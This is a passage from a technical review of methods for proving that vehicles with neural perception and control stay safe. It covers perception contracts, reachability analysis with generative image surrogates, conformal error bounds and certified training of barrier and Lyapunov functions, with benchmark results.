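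Miao and colleagues tested their method in the CARLA simulator on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with real perception networks it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. In the other 45, it had a collision or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe. In these 33, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the correction did not work simply by making the car drive very slowly.

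Miao and colleagues attribute the failures in the 12 remaining scenarios to the set of possible states, which did not always contain the true state. The controller evidently mattered too. On the same tracks and in the same weather, the correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third.

The method comes with a theorem that the corrected car stays safe if the true state is always in the set. Miao and colleagues built the set from repeated guesses by a Bayesian neural network, rather than calculating it from a contract they had proved correct. They trained the network, which has random weights and so gives a different answer each time, on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. Nothing guarantees that the set includes the true state. On new data it did so 91.2% of the time, which at ten pictures a second would mean a miss nearly every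 second.

The theorem also assumes that a command safe in the riskiest state is safe in all less risky ones. This is reasonable for following distance, at least if there is no car behind. It can fail for lane keeping if risk means distance from the centre. Under the contract $|w| \le 2 - |e|$, an estimate of zero could come from any offset between −1 and 1 m. If the program assumes +1 m, the controller moves the car by −0.5 m. A car actually at −0.9 m then ends up at −1.4 m, outside the safe set, whereas it would have stayed at −0.9 m without the correction.

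### Checking conformance on samples

Correctness concerns the controller and the vehicle, so developers can often prove it, but they usually check a camera network's conformance on sample images. The whole argument is only as good as that check. For the landing aircraft, about 98.6% of some 30,000 estimates from the 30 runs in accepted environments lay within the contract, leaving roughly 14 per run outside it. The safety proof's condition therefore failed repeatedly, though all 30 runs met the requirement. An isolated bad estimate probably moves an aircraft very little before the next estimate arrives. But the proof doesn't cover runs with estimates outside the contract, and 30 successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

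The result also depends on where the samples come from. The same contract contained 92.4% of estimates in the data used to build it and 98.6% along simulated approaches. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conformance figures carry over to real flights only if conditions follow the same distribution as the samples, and statistical bounds on perception error commonly share this limitation. An overall percentage also doesn't show whether the misses are concentrated in one set of conditions, such as a single fog bank.

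Conformance can be proved for small sets of images. In *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026), the network locates several points on an object, such as a parked aircraft, and the requirement limits their combined error because later calculations use all the points together. If the verification program shows that no image in the set can break this limit, the network conforms on the whole set. The result is unknown if the program finds an apparent violation, because it checks an enlarged set of possible outputs that may include some the network can't produce.

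The set consists of one original image, some altered versions and all weighted averages of them. It can cover a patch of changing brightness, but it describes movement poorly, because averaging two pictures taken from different positions gives two faint aircraft instead of one aircraft seen from halfway between. Proving conformance for every image a camera might take on an approach is a much larger task.

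Many safety arguments don't state any condition on perception. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of research on systems that combine software with physical processes, found that safety guarantees came with explicit perception assumptions less often than claims about feasibility or performance did. One of the exceptions was a proof that holds only if at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing. This condition is also a kind of contract, and it directly limits long streaks of misses.

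*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers write such assumptions into the interface between perception and the rest of the system. It stresses that a written contract isn't a guarantee by itself. It also recommends that perception report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold, so that the rest of the system can respond.

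### Contracts as training targets

Developers could also train a network to meet a contract. In the lane-offset example, the loss for each image could be

$$\max\big(0,\; |w| - (2 - |e|)\big)$$

An error of 1.5 m at the centre would give a loss of zero, while an error of 1.2 m at the edge would give a loss of 0.2. Each training image comes with its true offset, so computing this loss doesn't require a simulated drive or a gradient through the camera. For the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest treating every estimate on the list for the true state as correct. They think this freedom could lead to a better network but left the experiment for future work.

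Nobody appears to have published a test of a perception network trained directly on a contract. The risk-weighted loss of Corso and colleagues comes close, but it ranks errors by harm without setting a limit on them. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) turns formal safety rules for the whole system into scores and uses them as rewards to fine-tune a perception network. In simulation, the resulting systems were safer than those with ordinarily trained networks. The method avoids working out a permitted error for each state, but it also leaves no limit that a verifier could check afterwards.

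If the loss were zero everywhere inside the contract, training would stop improving the network's estimates once they met the limit, and a slight change in the light could then push them outside it. To prevent this, developers could train to a tighter limit or keep some of the ordinary loss.

They would also have to decide how closely to fit the target to the present controller. If the controller removed a quarter of the estimated offset at each step instead of half, the tolerable error would be $4 - 3|e|$. If it removed the whole estimated offset, the tolerable error would be 1 m everywhere. At the edge of the lane, the tolerable error is 1 m in all three cases. A network trained to stay within 1 m everywhere would therefore work with any of these controllers, but it would have to be more accurate at the centre of the lane than the present car requires.

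## Proving the requirement for the closed loop

A perception contract splits the safety proof into a part about the vehicle and a part about the camera network, and developers usually check the second part on samples. Reachability analysis instead tries to cover the whole loop in one calculation. It computes a set containing every state the vehicle can enter at each step and checks whether that set overlaps the unsafe states. If it never does, no run from the given starting states violates the requirement during the period analysed.

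### When the controller sees the true state

The calculation is simplest for a control network that receives the exact position and speed:

1. Enclose the starting states in a box, which is a range of values for each quantity.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give for any state in the box.
3. Advance the box by one time step using the equations of motion, and enclose the result in a new box.
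4. Check whether the new box overlaps the unsafe set.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the end of the period.

The second step needs an approximation. Many networks combine weighted sums with a unit called a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If a ReLU's input can be anything from −1 to 1, the program encloses its bent graph between straight lines. The upper line rises from an output of 0 at −1 to an output of 1 at 1, so at an input of zero it allows an output of 0.5, although the true output is 0. The program carries such lines through all the layers to get bounds on the command.

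Each box contains every state that the vehicle can reach, but it usually contains others too. An overlap with the unsafe set therefore doesn't prove that the vehicle can reach an unsafe state.

The lane-offset example shows how quickly this excess can grow. Suppose a control network reads the true offset $e$ and commands a change of $-0.5e$, give or take 0.1 m, so the next offset is $0.5e$, give or take 0.1 m. A crude program first bounds the command, then adds that range to the range of possible offsets. For a car that starts within 1 m of the centre, the command lies between −0.6 and 0.6 m, so the program puts the next offset between −1.6 and 1.6 m.

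| Step | Largest offset the car can reach | Largest offset in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 | 0.60 m | 1.60 m |
| 2 | 0.40 m | 2.50 m |
| 3 | 0.30 m | 3.85 m |

The car moves towards the centre, but the box grows by more than half at each step. In a lane 3.5 m wide, the proof fails at step 2, when the box passes 1.75 m. The program does not track how the command depends on the offset, so it combines a car on the far right with the steering meant for a car on the far left.

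### Reducing the excess

Splitting the starting set helps because a small box leaves less room for such impossible combinations. With four boxes, each 0.5 m wide, the largest computed offset after one step is 0.85 m instead of 1.6 m. With twenty boxes it is 0.65 m, close to the true 0.6 m. But halving the width of every box doubles the number of boxes if the state has one quantity, and multiplies it by 16 if the state has four.

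The program can also treat the network and the motion as one function. In the example, it would then bound $0.5e$ directly and get 0.6 m without any splitting.

Some excess remains if the program simplifies the enclosure after every step. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, had this problem with a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 100 × 100 cells, and rounded the enclosure outwards to whole cells after each step of 0.05 s. In what should be the safest cell, the car is almost 60 m away and moving at less than 0.3 m/s. It covers at most 1.5 cm in one step, but this is enough to touch the next cell, so the program counts that whole cell as reachable, 0.6 m closer to the obstacle. This repeats at every step until the enclosure contains a collision,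 and Cai and colleagues couldn't prove any cell safe this way.

Multi-step analysis reduces this error by joining several steps of the loop into one large network and rounding only at the end. Cai and colleagues proved 384 cells safe when they joined two steps and 2,669 when they joined three. Longer sequences made the network too large for the verifier.

They also had the controller act less often, so that each step moved the car farther and involved less rounding. Cutting the rate from 20 to 5 commands a second reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, while the number of cells found unsafe in simulation rose by only 4.4%. The slower controller was slightly less safe but much easier to verify, so the share of states proved safe is a poor way to compare two designs.

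Another remedy is to work backwards from the unsafe set and find the states that could lead into it. In the lane example, a car within 1.75 m of the centre is within 0.975 m one step later, so no state inside the lane leads out of it. The crude box of ±1.6 m after the first step is then enough to finish the proof, although the forward calculation would have failed at the next step. In general, a program can calculate forwards while its boxes are still small and then show that no state in the last box can lead to the unsafe set. A barrier function, a formula that marks off a set the vehicle can't leave, serves a similar purpose.

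### Branch and bound

Branch and bound saves work by splitting a problem only where the bounds are too loose to decide it, much as RampoNN split groups of runs. It stops when it has proved every part or found a real counterexample.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) extended this method from single networks to closed loops. Their program, CLIPPER, can split the range of a state at any time step, not only at the start. It can also treat a ReLU's positive and negative inputs as separate cases, which lets it represent that unit exactly. In two tests that allowed 96 pieces, splitting at later steps as well made the final enclosure 1.4 and 1.7 times tighter than splitting only the starting states.

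They tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools. The requirement holds in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six. It also computed reachable sets for the four problems in which the requirement fails, so it solved ten in all. CORA, the best of the five other tools, solved eight. The table shows how many seconds three tools took on some of the problems in which the requirement holds.

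| Problem | Quantities in the state | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | No proof | 20.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | 13.3 | No proof |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 865.1 | 265.1 | No proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | No proof | No proof | No proof |

CORA's advantage on the unicycle and navigation problems probably comes from the shape of its enclosures, which can turn with the set. CLIPPER reports boxes whose sides stay parallel to the axes, and these fit badly when a vehicle turns. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box of twice its area, so ten such turns, each with a new box, would multiply the area by about a thousand.

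Verification can fail even when a system has few quantities. CLIPPER computed a reachable set for an aircraft with 12 quantities but failed on a spacecraft docking problem with four. All these proofs assume that the controller knows the true state. Akinwande and colleagues converted the continuous motion into time steps, so their proofs don't cover the moments between steps.

### Replacing the camera with a generative model

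With a camera in the loop, the second step of the calculation needs the set of images that the network might receive in each state. No formula gives this set. Geometric camera models can calculate images of simple scenes, but they don't capture weather, skid marks or passing cars. Splitting the space of possible images into boxes isn't feasible either. Even an image of 8 × 16 pixels has 128 brightness values, and halving the range of each would give $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) boxes.

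In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a perception surrogate, a generative model that turns a state into images the camera might produce in that state. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images, a second network learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. The generator took an aircraft's position and heading, plus two random numbers that account for differences between images of the same state. They attached it to the perception network of a taxiing aircraft. The combined network takes four numbers instead of 128 pixels, so existing verifiers can handle it.

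They divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

These results hold for every image that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulator images from one 200 m stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day for later work. To check how well the generator covered those images, they calculated the distance from each one to the closest image it can produce. The same check showed that an alternative generator seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have left out every view of a dash.

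If the surrogate can't produce the glare that makes the real network err, the proof may succeed although the vehicle is unsafe, while images that no camera would take may make the proof fail for a safe vehicle. Katz and colleagues found strange images at the edge of the random inputs' range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. The generator still covered the training images about as well.

The random inputs also make verification harder, because the verifier must allow for their whole range in every state. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed them by using a deterministic world model, which produces exactly one image for each state. To find which parts of an image matter to the controller, they covered small patches and recorded how much its command changed. Training then gave more weight to the pixels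 in those parts and penalised any difference between the commands for the real and the generated image.

For a simulated braking car, this narrowed the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the satisfaction margin from 1.83 m to 0.48 m. Across four test systems, the gap was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But part of that gain comes from proving less, since a model with one image per state leaves out changes in light and weather. The training can also fit the surrogate too closely to one controller. When Geng and colleagues put much more weight on matching the commands, the image errors grew up to elevenfold while the simulated runs stayed close to the real ones. Such a surrogate might be misleading for a different controller.

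The images still caused most of the excess, on average 67% to 78% depending on the system, and the vehicle's motion caused the rest. The images' share was larger for larger boxes. Geng and colleagues therefore split each box along the quantity that most changes the controller's commands over a simulated run. For a cart balancing a pole, this left 8% of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 22% when they halved every quantity. For the braking car, 56% remained undecided.

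### Deciding every cell of the braking problem

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) analysed the same 10,000 cells as Cai and colleagues, who had left some of them undecided. They used the same GAN, which generates greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels. The car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle, and a cell counts as safe only if this holds for every state in the cell and every image that the GAN can produce.

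The program first runs 5,000 random simulations in each cell and marks the cell unsafe if any of them ends in a collision. For the remaining cells it tries forward analysis, splitting, multi-step analysis and backward analysis, in that order.

For colour images, the GAN from the earlier study was too large to verify. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a world model that takes the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, as an extra input. The distance and speed determine the layout of the image, and the sun's height adjusts its brightness and colours. A proof therefore covers a known range of conditions, whereas nobody can say what weather corresponds to a range of the GAN's random inputs. The model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the GAN, and reproduced unseen simulator images better. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical, it scored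 0.82 and the GAN 0.49.

| Images and verifier | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new program decided every greyscale cell, including the 38.7% that had been undecided. Only one of those cells turned out to be unsafe, so nearly all of them had been undecided because of the excess in the earlier calculation, not because of any danger to the car.

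Most of the 3,464 unsafe cells have little to do with the network. The simulated car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. By this calculation, just under a third of all combinations of speed and distance lead to a collision even with perfect perception. Better perception could make at most about 300 of the unsafe cells safe. Some of these also contain safe states, because a single collision marks a whole cell as unsafe.

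Backward analysis proved 3,774 of the 6,536 safe greyscale cells and 4,216 of the 4,677 safe colour cells. Multi-step analysis, which had produced all of the earlier study's proofs, proved three more greyscale cells and no more colour cells. Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why it contributed so little.

About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours went into the cells that the earlier verifier had left open. On the colour version, the program had decided 82% of the cells and had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing the colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total, if the last cells need as much computing as they did for greyscale images. The computation is this large even though the state has only two numbers and the image is smaller than most phone icons.

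More accurate networks can also be harder to verify. The colour result uses a simple convolutional perception network instead of the attention network in the original benchmark. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours per network, the program proved the requirement for 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's average distance error was 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the convolutional network. A manufacturer might therefore have to choose between a more accurate detector and a proof that the system meets its requirement.

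The proofs cover intermittent errors. The surrogate's extra inputs may change at every step, so the colour proofs hold even if the sun jumps from the horizon to overhead between two pictures. Unlike the calculations that treat errors as independent, they need no assumption about how likely any sequence is. But the height of the sun is the only condition that varies. The proofs don't cover rain, fog, or roads unlike those in the simulated town that supplied the training images.

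The model only approximates the simulated camera, even for the conditions it includes, and nobody has tested it against a real one. This also limits the results for cells found unsafe, since a collision may depend on an image that the real camera would never produce. Akinwande and colleagues also don't rule out rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

Extending such a proof to the real vehicle would require a bound on the difference between the surrogate and the camera. Geng and colleagues suggest a statistical bound on how much runs with the surrogate differ from runs with the camera, but leave it for future work. Zheng and colleagues list the fidelity of such abstractions as an open research problem.

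### Bounding perception error from recorded runs

A developer can avoid modelling images by measuring the error in the network's estimates. The proof then assumes that the error stays within the measured bounds, and statistics give the probability that it does.

The usual tool is conformal prediction. Suppose a developer records 99 runs and notes the largest perception error in each. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. This works for any distribution of errors, and the errors within a run may depend on each other.

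A single bound for the whole run is often too loose, because a network may be accurate nearly everywhere and poor in one corner. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, compute a separate bound for each region of states:

1. Divide the states into regions, using some of the recorded runs to find a division that gives tight bounds.
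2. Assign each region a share $\alpha_i$ of the allowed failure probability $\alpha$.
3. From other runs, calculate an error bound for each region that holds throughout a new run with probability at least $1 - \alpha_i$.
4. Run an ordinary reachability analysis in which the error can take any value within the bound for the current region.

The probability that at least one bound fails is no larger than the sum of the shares. If $\alpha$ = 5%, the vehicle therefore has at least a 95% probability of staying inside the computed reachable sets for the whole run. The bounds act as a perception contract with a known probability of conformance.

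Geng and colleagues compared this with an earlier method that sets a bound for each time step instead of each region. One test was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from deliberately blurred images. In the other test, a one-tenth-scale racing car took a corner using 21 laser distance readings instead of a camera. They recorded 4,000 runs of each system and kept half for testing. The table compares the versions that produced the smallest reachable sets.

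| | Mountain Car, by region | Mountain Car, by time step | Racing car, by region | Racing car, by time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Guaranteed distance from the wall | – | – | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |

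On Mountain Car, using seven regions reduced the total size of the sets by 21%, but the analysis took five times as long. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than with the earlier method. On the racing car, the division into regions made little practical difference. The sets were only half a percent smaller, and the guaranteed distance grew by about 1 cm.

Much of the computing time for the racing car was due to its controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. When some states in the reachable set call for left and others for right, the program must follow both branches, so the number of branches can double at every step. Geng and colleagues limit the number by merging similar branches into one larger enclosure. With a limit of 25 branches, the analysis took 49 hours and guaranteed only that the car would stay at least 9 cm from the wall. With a limit of 100, it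 took 109 hours and guaranteed 20.95 cm, and higher limits didn't improve that distance.

A 95% guarantee is weak for a safety requirement, since up to one run in twenty may leave the reachable sets. A run that leaves them may not hit the wall, but the proof no longer covers it. To get a finite bound that fails in at most one run in a million, a developer would have to record at least 999,999 runs for a single region, and more if the allowed probability is divided among several regions.

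For the guarantee to hold, new runs must also follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, including their starting states, as with contracts checked on samples. The blurred images in the Mountain Car test differed from the network's training images, but Geng and colleagues calculated the bounds from equally blurred runs, so the guarantee covers that blur. It wouldn't cover stronger blur or fog. A new controller would need new recordings because it would take the car through different states.

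## Training a controller so that the proof succeeds

The proofs in the last section start from a finished network, and some of them failed on networks that were probably safe. A developer who is still training the network can instead change it until the proof succeeds. So far this has worked for control networks that receive a few numbers, such as a position and a speed.

The usual approach trains the controller together with a second function, called a certificate, that assigns a number to each state. The system is safe if these numbers meet a few conditions, each about a single state and what happens immediately afterwards. If the conditions hold throughout a region, they can prove safety for an unlimited time, whereas reachability analysis follows the vehicle step by step.

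### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function $B$ separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. It must meet three conditions:

- $B(x) \le 0$ in every starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ in every unsafe state.
- $dB/dt < 0$ wherever $B(x) = 0$.

A run can become unsafe only if $B$ rises through zero, but the third condition requires $B$ to be falling there, so the controlled system can't become unsafe.

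A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that the system settles at a target state, such as the centre of the lane. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run. For a controller that acts in steps, decreasing means that $V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t)$ for every state $x_t$ except the target.

Both are easy to check for a car that steers back towards the lane centre at a rate proportional to its offset $c$, so that $dc/dt = -0.5c$. The car starts within 1 m of the centre, and offsets of 1.75 m or more are unsafe. Try $B(c) = c^2 - 2.25$. In the starting states $B$ is at most −1.25, and in the unsafe states it is at least 0.81. It equals zero at an offset of 1.5 m on either side, where

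$$\frac{dB}{dt} = 2c \cdot (-0.5c) = -c^2 = -2.25$$

All three conditions hold, so the car never drifts more than 1.5 m from the centre. The function $V(c) = c^2$ works as the Lyapunov function because its rate of change, $-c^2$, is negative except at the centre.

In practice, developers prove that $V$ decreases within a limited box of states. They then look for the largest level $\rho$ for which all states with $V(x) < \rho$ lie inside the box. These states form the certified region, and a run that starts there can't leave because $V$ would have to rise.

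### Why a good controller can be hard to prove

Sometimes the proof fails because the certificate actually violates a condition in states that the tests missed. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart. After the first stage of training, all the sampled runs reached the target, but none of the networks passed a targeted search for states in which $V$ fails to decrease. After a second stage that trained on such states, all of them passed both the search and formal verification. Such a violation invalidates the proof even though the cart can still recover from a state in which $V$ briefly rises.

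The proof can also fail because the verifier's bounds are too loose. Suppose the car corrects its course in steps and removes a share $k$ of its offset $e$ each time, so the next offset is $(1-k)e$. With $V = e^2$, the change in $V$ is

$$(1-k)^2 e^2 - e^2$$

This is negative for any $k$ between 0 and 2. A simple verifier might check all offsets from 0.4 to 1.0 m at once and bound the two terms separately. The first term is at most $(1-k)^2$, and the second subtracts at least 0.16, so the upper bound is $(1-k)^2 - 0.16$. With $k = 0.5$ the bound is +0.09, so the proof fails even though the controller works and the true change is never above −0.12. With $k = 0.7$ the bound is −0.07 and the proof succeeds.

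Training that lowers this bound would raise $k$ until it exceeds 0.6. Alternatively, the verifier could prove the controller with $k = 0.5$ by splitting the range at 0.7 m. But with either controller, no amount of splitting helps at the centre, because the bound for any range that includes zero is positive. Verifiers commonly leave out a small area around the target for a similar reason. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) point out in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* that the proof then can't establish that the system converges to the exact target.

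Even the way a formula is written affects the bounds. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example in which two algebraically identical versions of a condition have computed ranges of −5.75 to 1.5 and −5 to 0. The proof requires that the value is never positive, so only the second version succeeds. The first range is wider because that version repeats uncertain quantities more often, and the program treats each appearance as independent.

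### The learner-verifier loop

In the older of the two main training schemes, a learner proposes a controller and a certificate, and a verifier looks for states that violate the conditions. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's version has five steps:

1. Train the control network to imitate a conventional controller designed for a linear approximation of the system.
2. Keep the controller fixed and train $V$ on sampled states.
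3. Train both networks together, penalising states in which $V$ fails to decrease. At regular intervals, search for new violations and add them to the training data.
4. Give both networks to the verifier, which divides the region into cells and bounds the largest change in $V$ in each.
5. If the verifier returns violating states, add them to the data and go back to step 3. If every bound is negative, stop.

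The method includes the first two steps because joint training from random weights often fails. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also use network designs that keep $V$ zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any weights, so the verifier only has to check that $V$ decreases. They tested the method on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle.

The loop resembles retraining a perception network on failures, and it may also never end. But this verifier covers every state in the cells, so if the loop finishes successfully, it has produced a proof.

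### Adversarial training over states

The search for violations in step 3 uses the same kind of attack as adversarial training. Ideally, training would solve

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{x \in X}\; \big[V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)\big], \qquad x_t = x$$

where $\theta$ contains the weights of both networks. The inner search covers all the states in a region $X$ instead of small changes to one image, and the loss is the closed-loop condition instead of the error in a label. Computing it involves the controller and the vehicle's motion, and it needs no labels. The search space is also far smaller, with perhaps two to ten numbers instead of the braking car's 1.8 million colour values, which is why a proof over the whole region is feasible.

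The search can also include disturbances. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) trained a controller for a pendulum whose motor torque could be off by up to a tenth of its limit. The inner search looked for the worst combination of state and disturbance. When it found no more violations, the program enlarged the region and continued.

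Training enlarged the certified region by 52%, from 8.2 to 12.5, measured as an area in the plane of angle and angular speed. An older method had certified only 0.16 for the initial controller, so the total gain was 78-fold. Most of that gain came from the better verifier, which had raised the area to 8.2 before any training.

After training, the attack found no violations in a region of 13.1, slightly larger than the certified 12.5. The reason for such gaps is that an attack may miss the worst state, while a verifier may overestimate the harm:

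$$\text{worst violation found} \;\le\; \text{true worst violation} \;\le\; \text{verifier's bound}$$

Training can push the left-hand side below zero without proving anything. Once the right-hand side is below zero, the condition holds throughout the region.

### Training on the verifier's bound

The second scheme, certified training, therefore minimises the right-hand side directly. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) applied it to controllers with a method called CT-BaB:

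1. Divide the region into boxes, typically tens of thousands.
2. Enclose the networks and the motion between linear bounds, and compute an upper bound on the violation in each box.
3. Adjust the weights of the controller and $V$ to lower these bounds, along with the worst violations that an attack finds.
4. Split every box whose bound is still positive, along the side that lowers the loss most, and continue training.
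5. At the end, hand all the boxes to a verifier, which splits the unproven ones further until it has proved them all.

The loss also rewards a large certified region. Without this term, training could satisfy the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with the method in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), which trains on counterexamples. The quadrotor is a drone that moves in a vertical plane. In the last row, the controller doesn't receive the true state, so the proof also has to cover the errors of a program that estimates the state. The last column is calculated from the published box sizes.

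| System | Quantities in the state | Training on counterexamples: region, proof time | CT-BaB: region, proof time | Share of the whole box that CT-BaB certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239, 33 s | 505, 1.8 s | 88% |
| Path-following vehicle, large steering limit | 2 | 18.3, 39 s | 20.8, 3 s | 58% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 3.29, 1.1 h | 54.4, 49 s | 1% |
| Quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.8 h | 0.1% |

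The proof times exclude training, which took CT-BaB 1.5 and 2 hours for the two quadrotors. They also depend on reusing the boxes from training. When the verifier started again from the whole region, it took 144 s for the first quadrotor and hadn't finished the second after 12 hours.

The percentages are low partly because the largest ball that fits in an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6% of it. Even allowing for this, the guarantee for the drone with an estimated state holds only very close to its target.

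A fixed box also limits how large the region can become. For the cart and pole, CT-BaB certified a region with a volume of 1.35 in a box with a volume of 16, and the proof took 2.7 s. The two-stage method enlarges its box during training and certified a volume of about 306 on average, but one proof took 21 hours. One method treats time as discrete steps and the other treats it as continuous, which accounts for some of the difference in proof time.

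### Set-based training of barrier functions

If a loss bounds every condition over every relevant state, a loss of zero is itself the proof, and no separate verifier is needed. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use this principle to train barrier functions. Each round of training has five steps:

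1. Pass the whole set of unsafe states through the network and compute a lower bound $\underline{B}_U$ on its output.
2. Do the same for the starting states and compute an upper bound $\overline{B}_I$.
3. Split the state space repeatedly and discard the pieces in which $B$ can't be zero.
4. For each remaining piece $i$, compute an upper bound $\overline{D}_i$ on $dB/dt$.
5. Add up the violations and adjust the weights, or stop if the total is zero.

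With $\varepsilon$ for a small positive number, the total is

$$\max(0,\, \varepsilon - \underline{B}_U) + \max(0,\, \overline{B}_I) + \sum_i \max(0,\, \overline{D}_i + \varepsilon)$$

The sets are zonotopes, shapes that can lean and have more sides than a box, so they often enclose a set more tightly.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared their program with FOSSIL and SynNBC, two programs that use the learner-verifier loop. They ran 13 benchmarks with ten random initialisations each. The table shows average times for seven of the benchmarks, and success rates where they were below 100%.

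| Benchmark | Set-based training | FOSSIL | SynNBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 4 states | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 11.6 s |
| Linear, 6 states | 3.1 s | 12.2 s (70%) | 6.3 s |
| Linear, 8 states | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (80%) | 25.6 s |
| Polynomial, 2 states, curved unsafe region | 5.2 s | 5.7 s (90%) | Failed |
| Polynomial, 3 states | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 1.2 s |
| Exponential, 2 states | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | Not supported |
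| Sine terms, 9 states | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | Not supported |

Set-based training succeeded in every run on all 13 benchmarks. SynNBC solved only five, because it can't handle non-polynomial motion or several separate unsafe regions. The paper's own results show that FOSSIL was faster than set-based training on four of the 13, by a factor of nearly 200 on the exponential one, although the paper calls FOSSIL "consistently slower".

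On the linear system with eight states, FOSSIL averaged 17.4 cycles of training and verification, and SynNBC averaged 3.3. Set-based training needed no such cycles but ran for an average of 643 rounds. Cycles and rounds aren't comparable, because a single FOSSIL cycle can contain up to 1,000 rounds.

The perfect success rate also depends on settings that Kranzlmüller and colleagues chose separately for each benchmark. When they varied the network and the fineness of the splitting, success on the three-state polynomial system ranged from 0% to 100%. In eight of the 13 benchmarks, including every one with more than three states, the network was a single linear layer, so its boundary between safe and unsafe states was flat and much easier to bound than a curved one. The nine-state result is therefore little evidence of how well the method would work for a vehicle that needs a more complicated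 barrier.

These experiments certified systems with fixed behaviour and trained no controller. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) also gives a loss for training a controller and a barrier function together, and a loss of zero proves that the system is safe. Both must be monotone networks, whose outputs never fall when an input rises. The largest and smallest outputs of such a network over a box of inputs occur at two opposite corners, so they are easy to compute.

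### How many states a proof can cover

The work grows quickly with the number of state variables. CT-BaB finished training the pendulum controller with about 69,000 boxes, and the verifier examined only 12 further pieces. For the quadrotor with six state variables, training ended with 29 million boxes and the verifier examined 154 million pieces. For the version with eight, it examined 2.7 billion. Shi and colleagues warn that verification may be impossible for systems with too many state variables, even after certified training.

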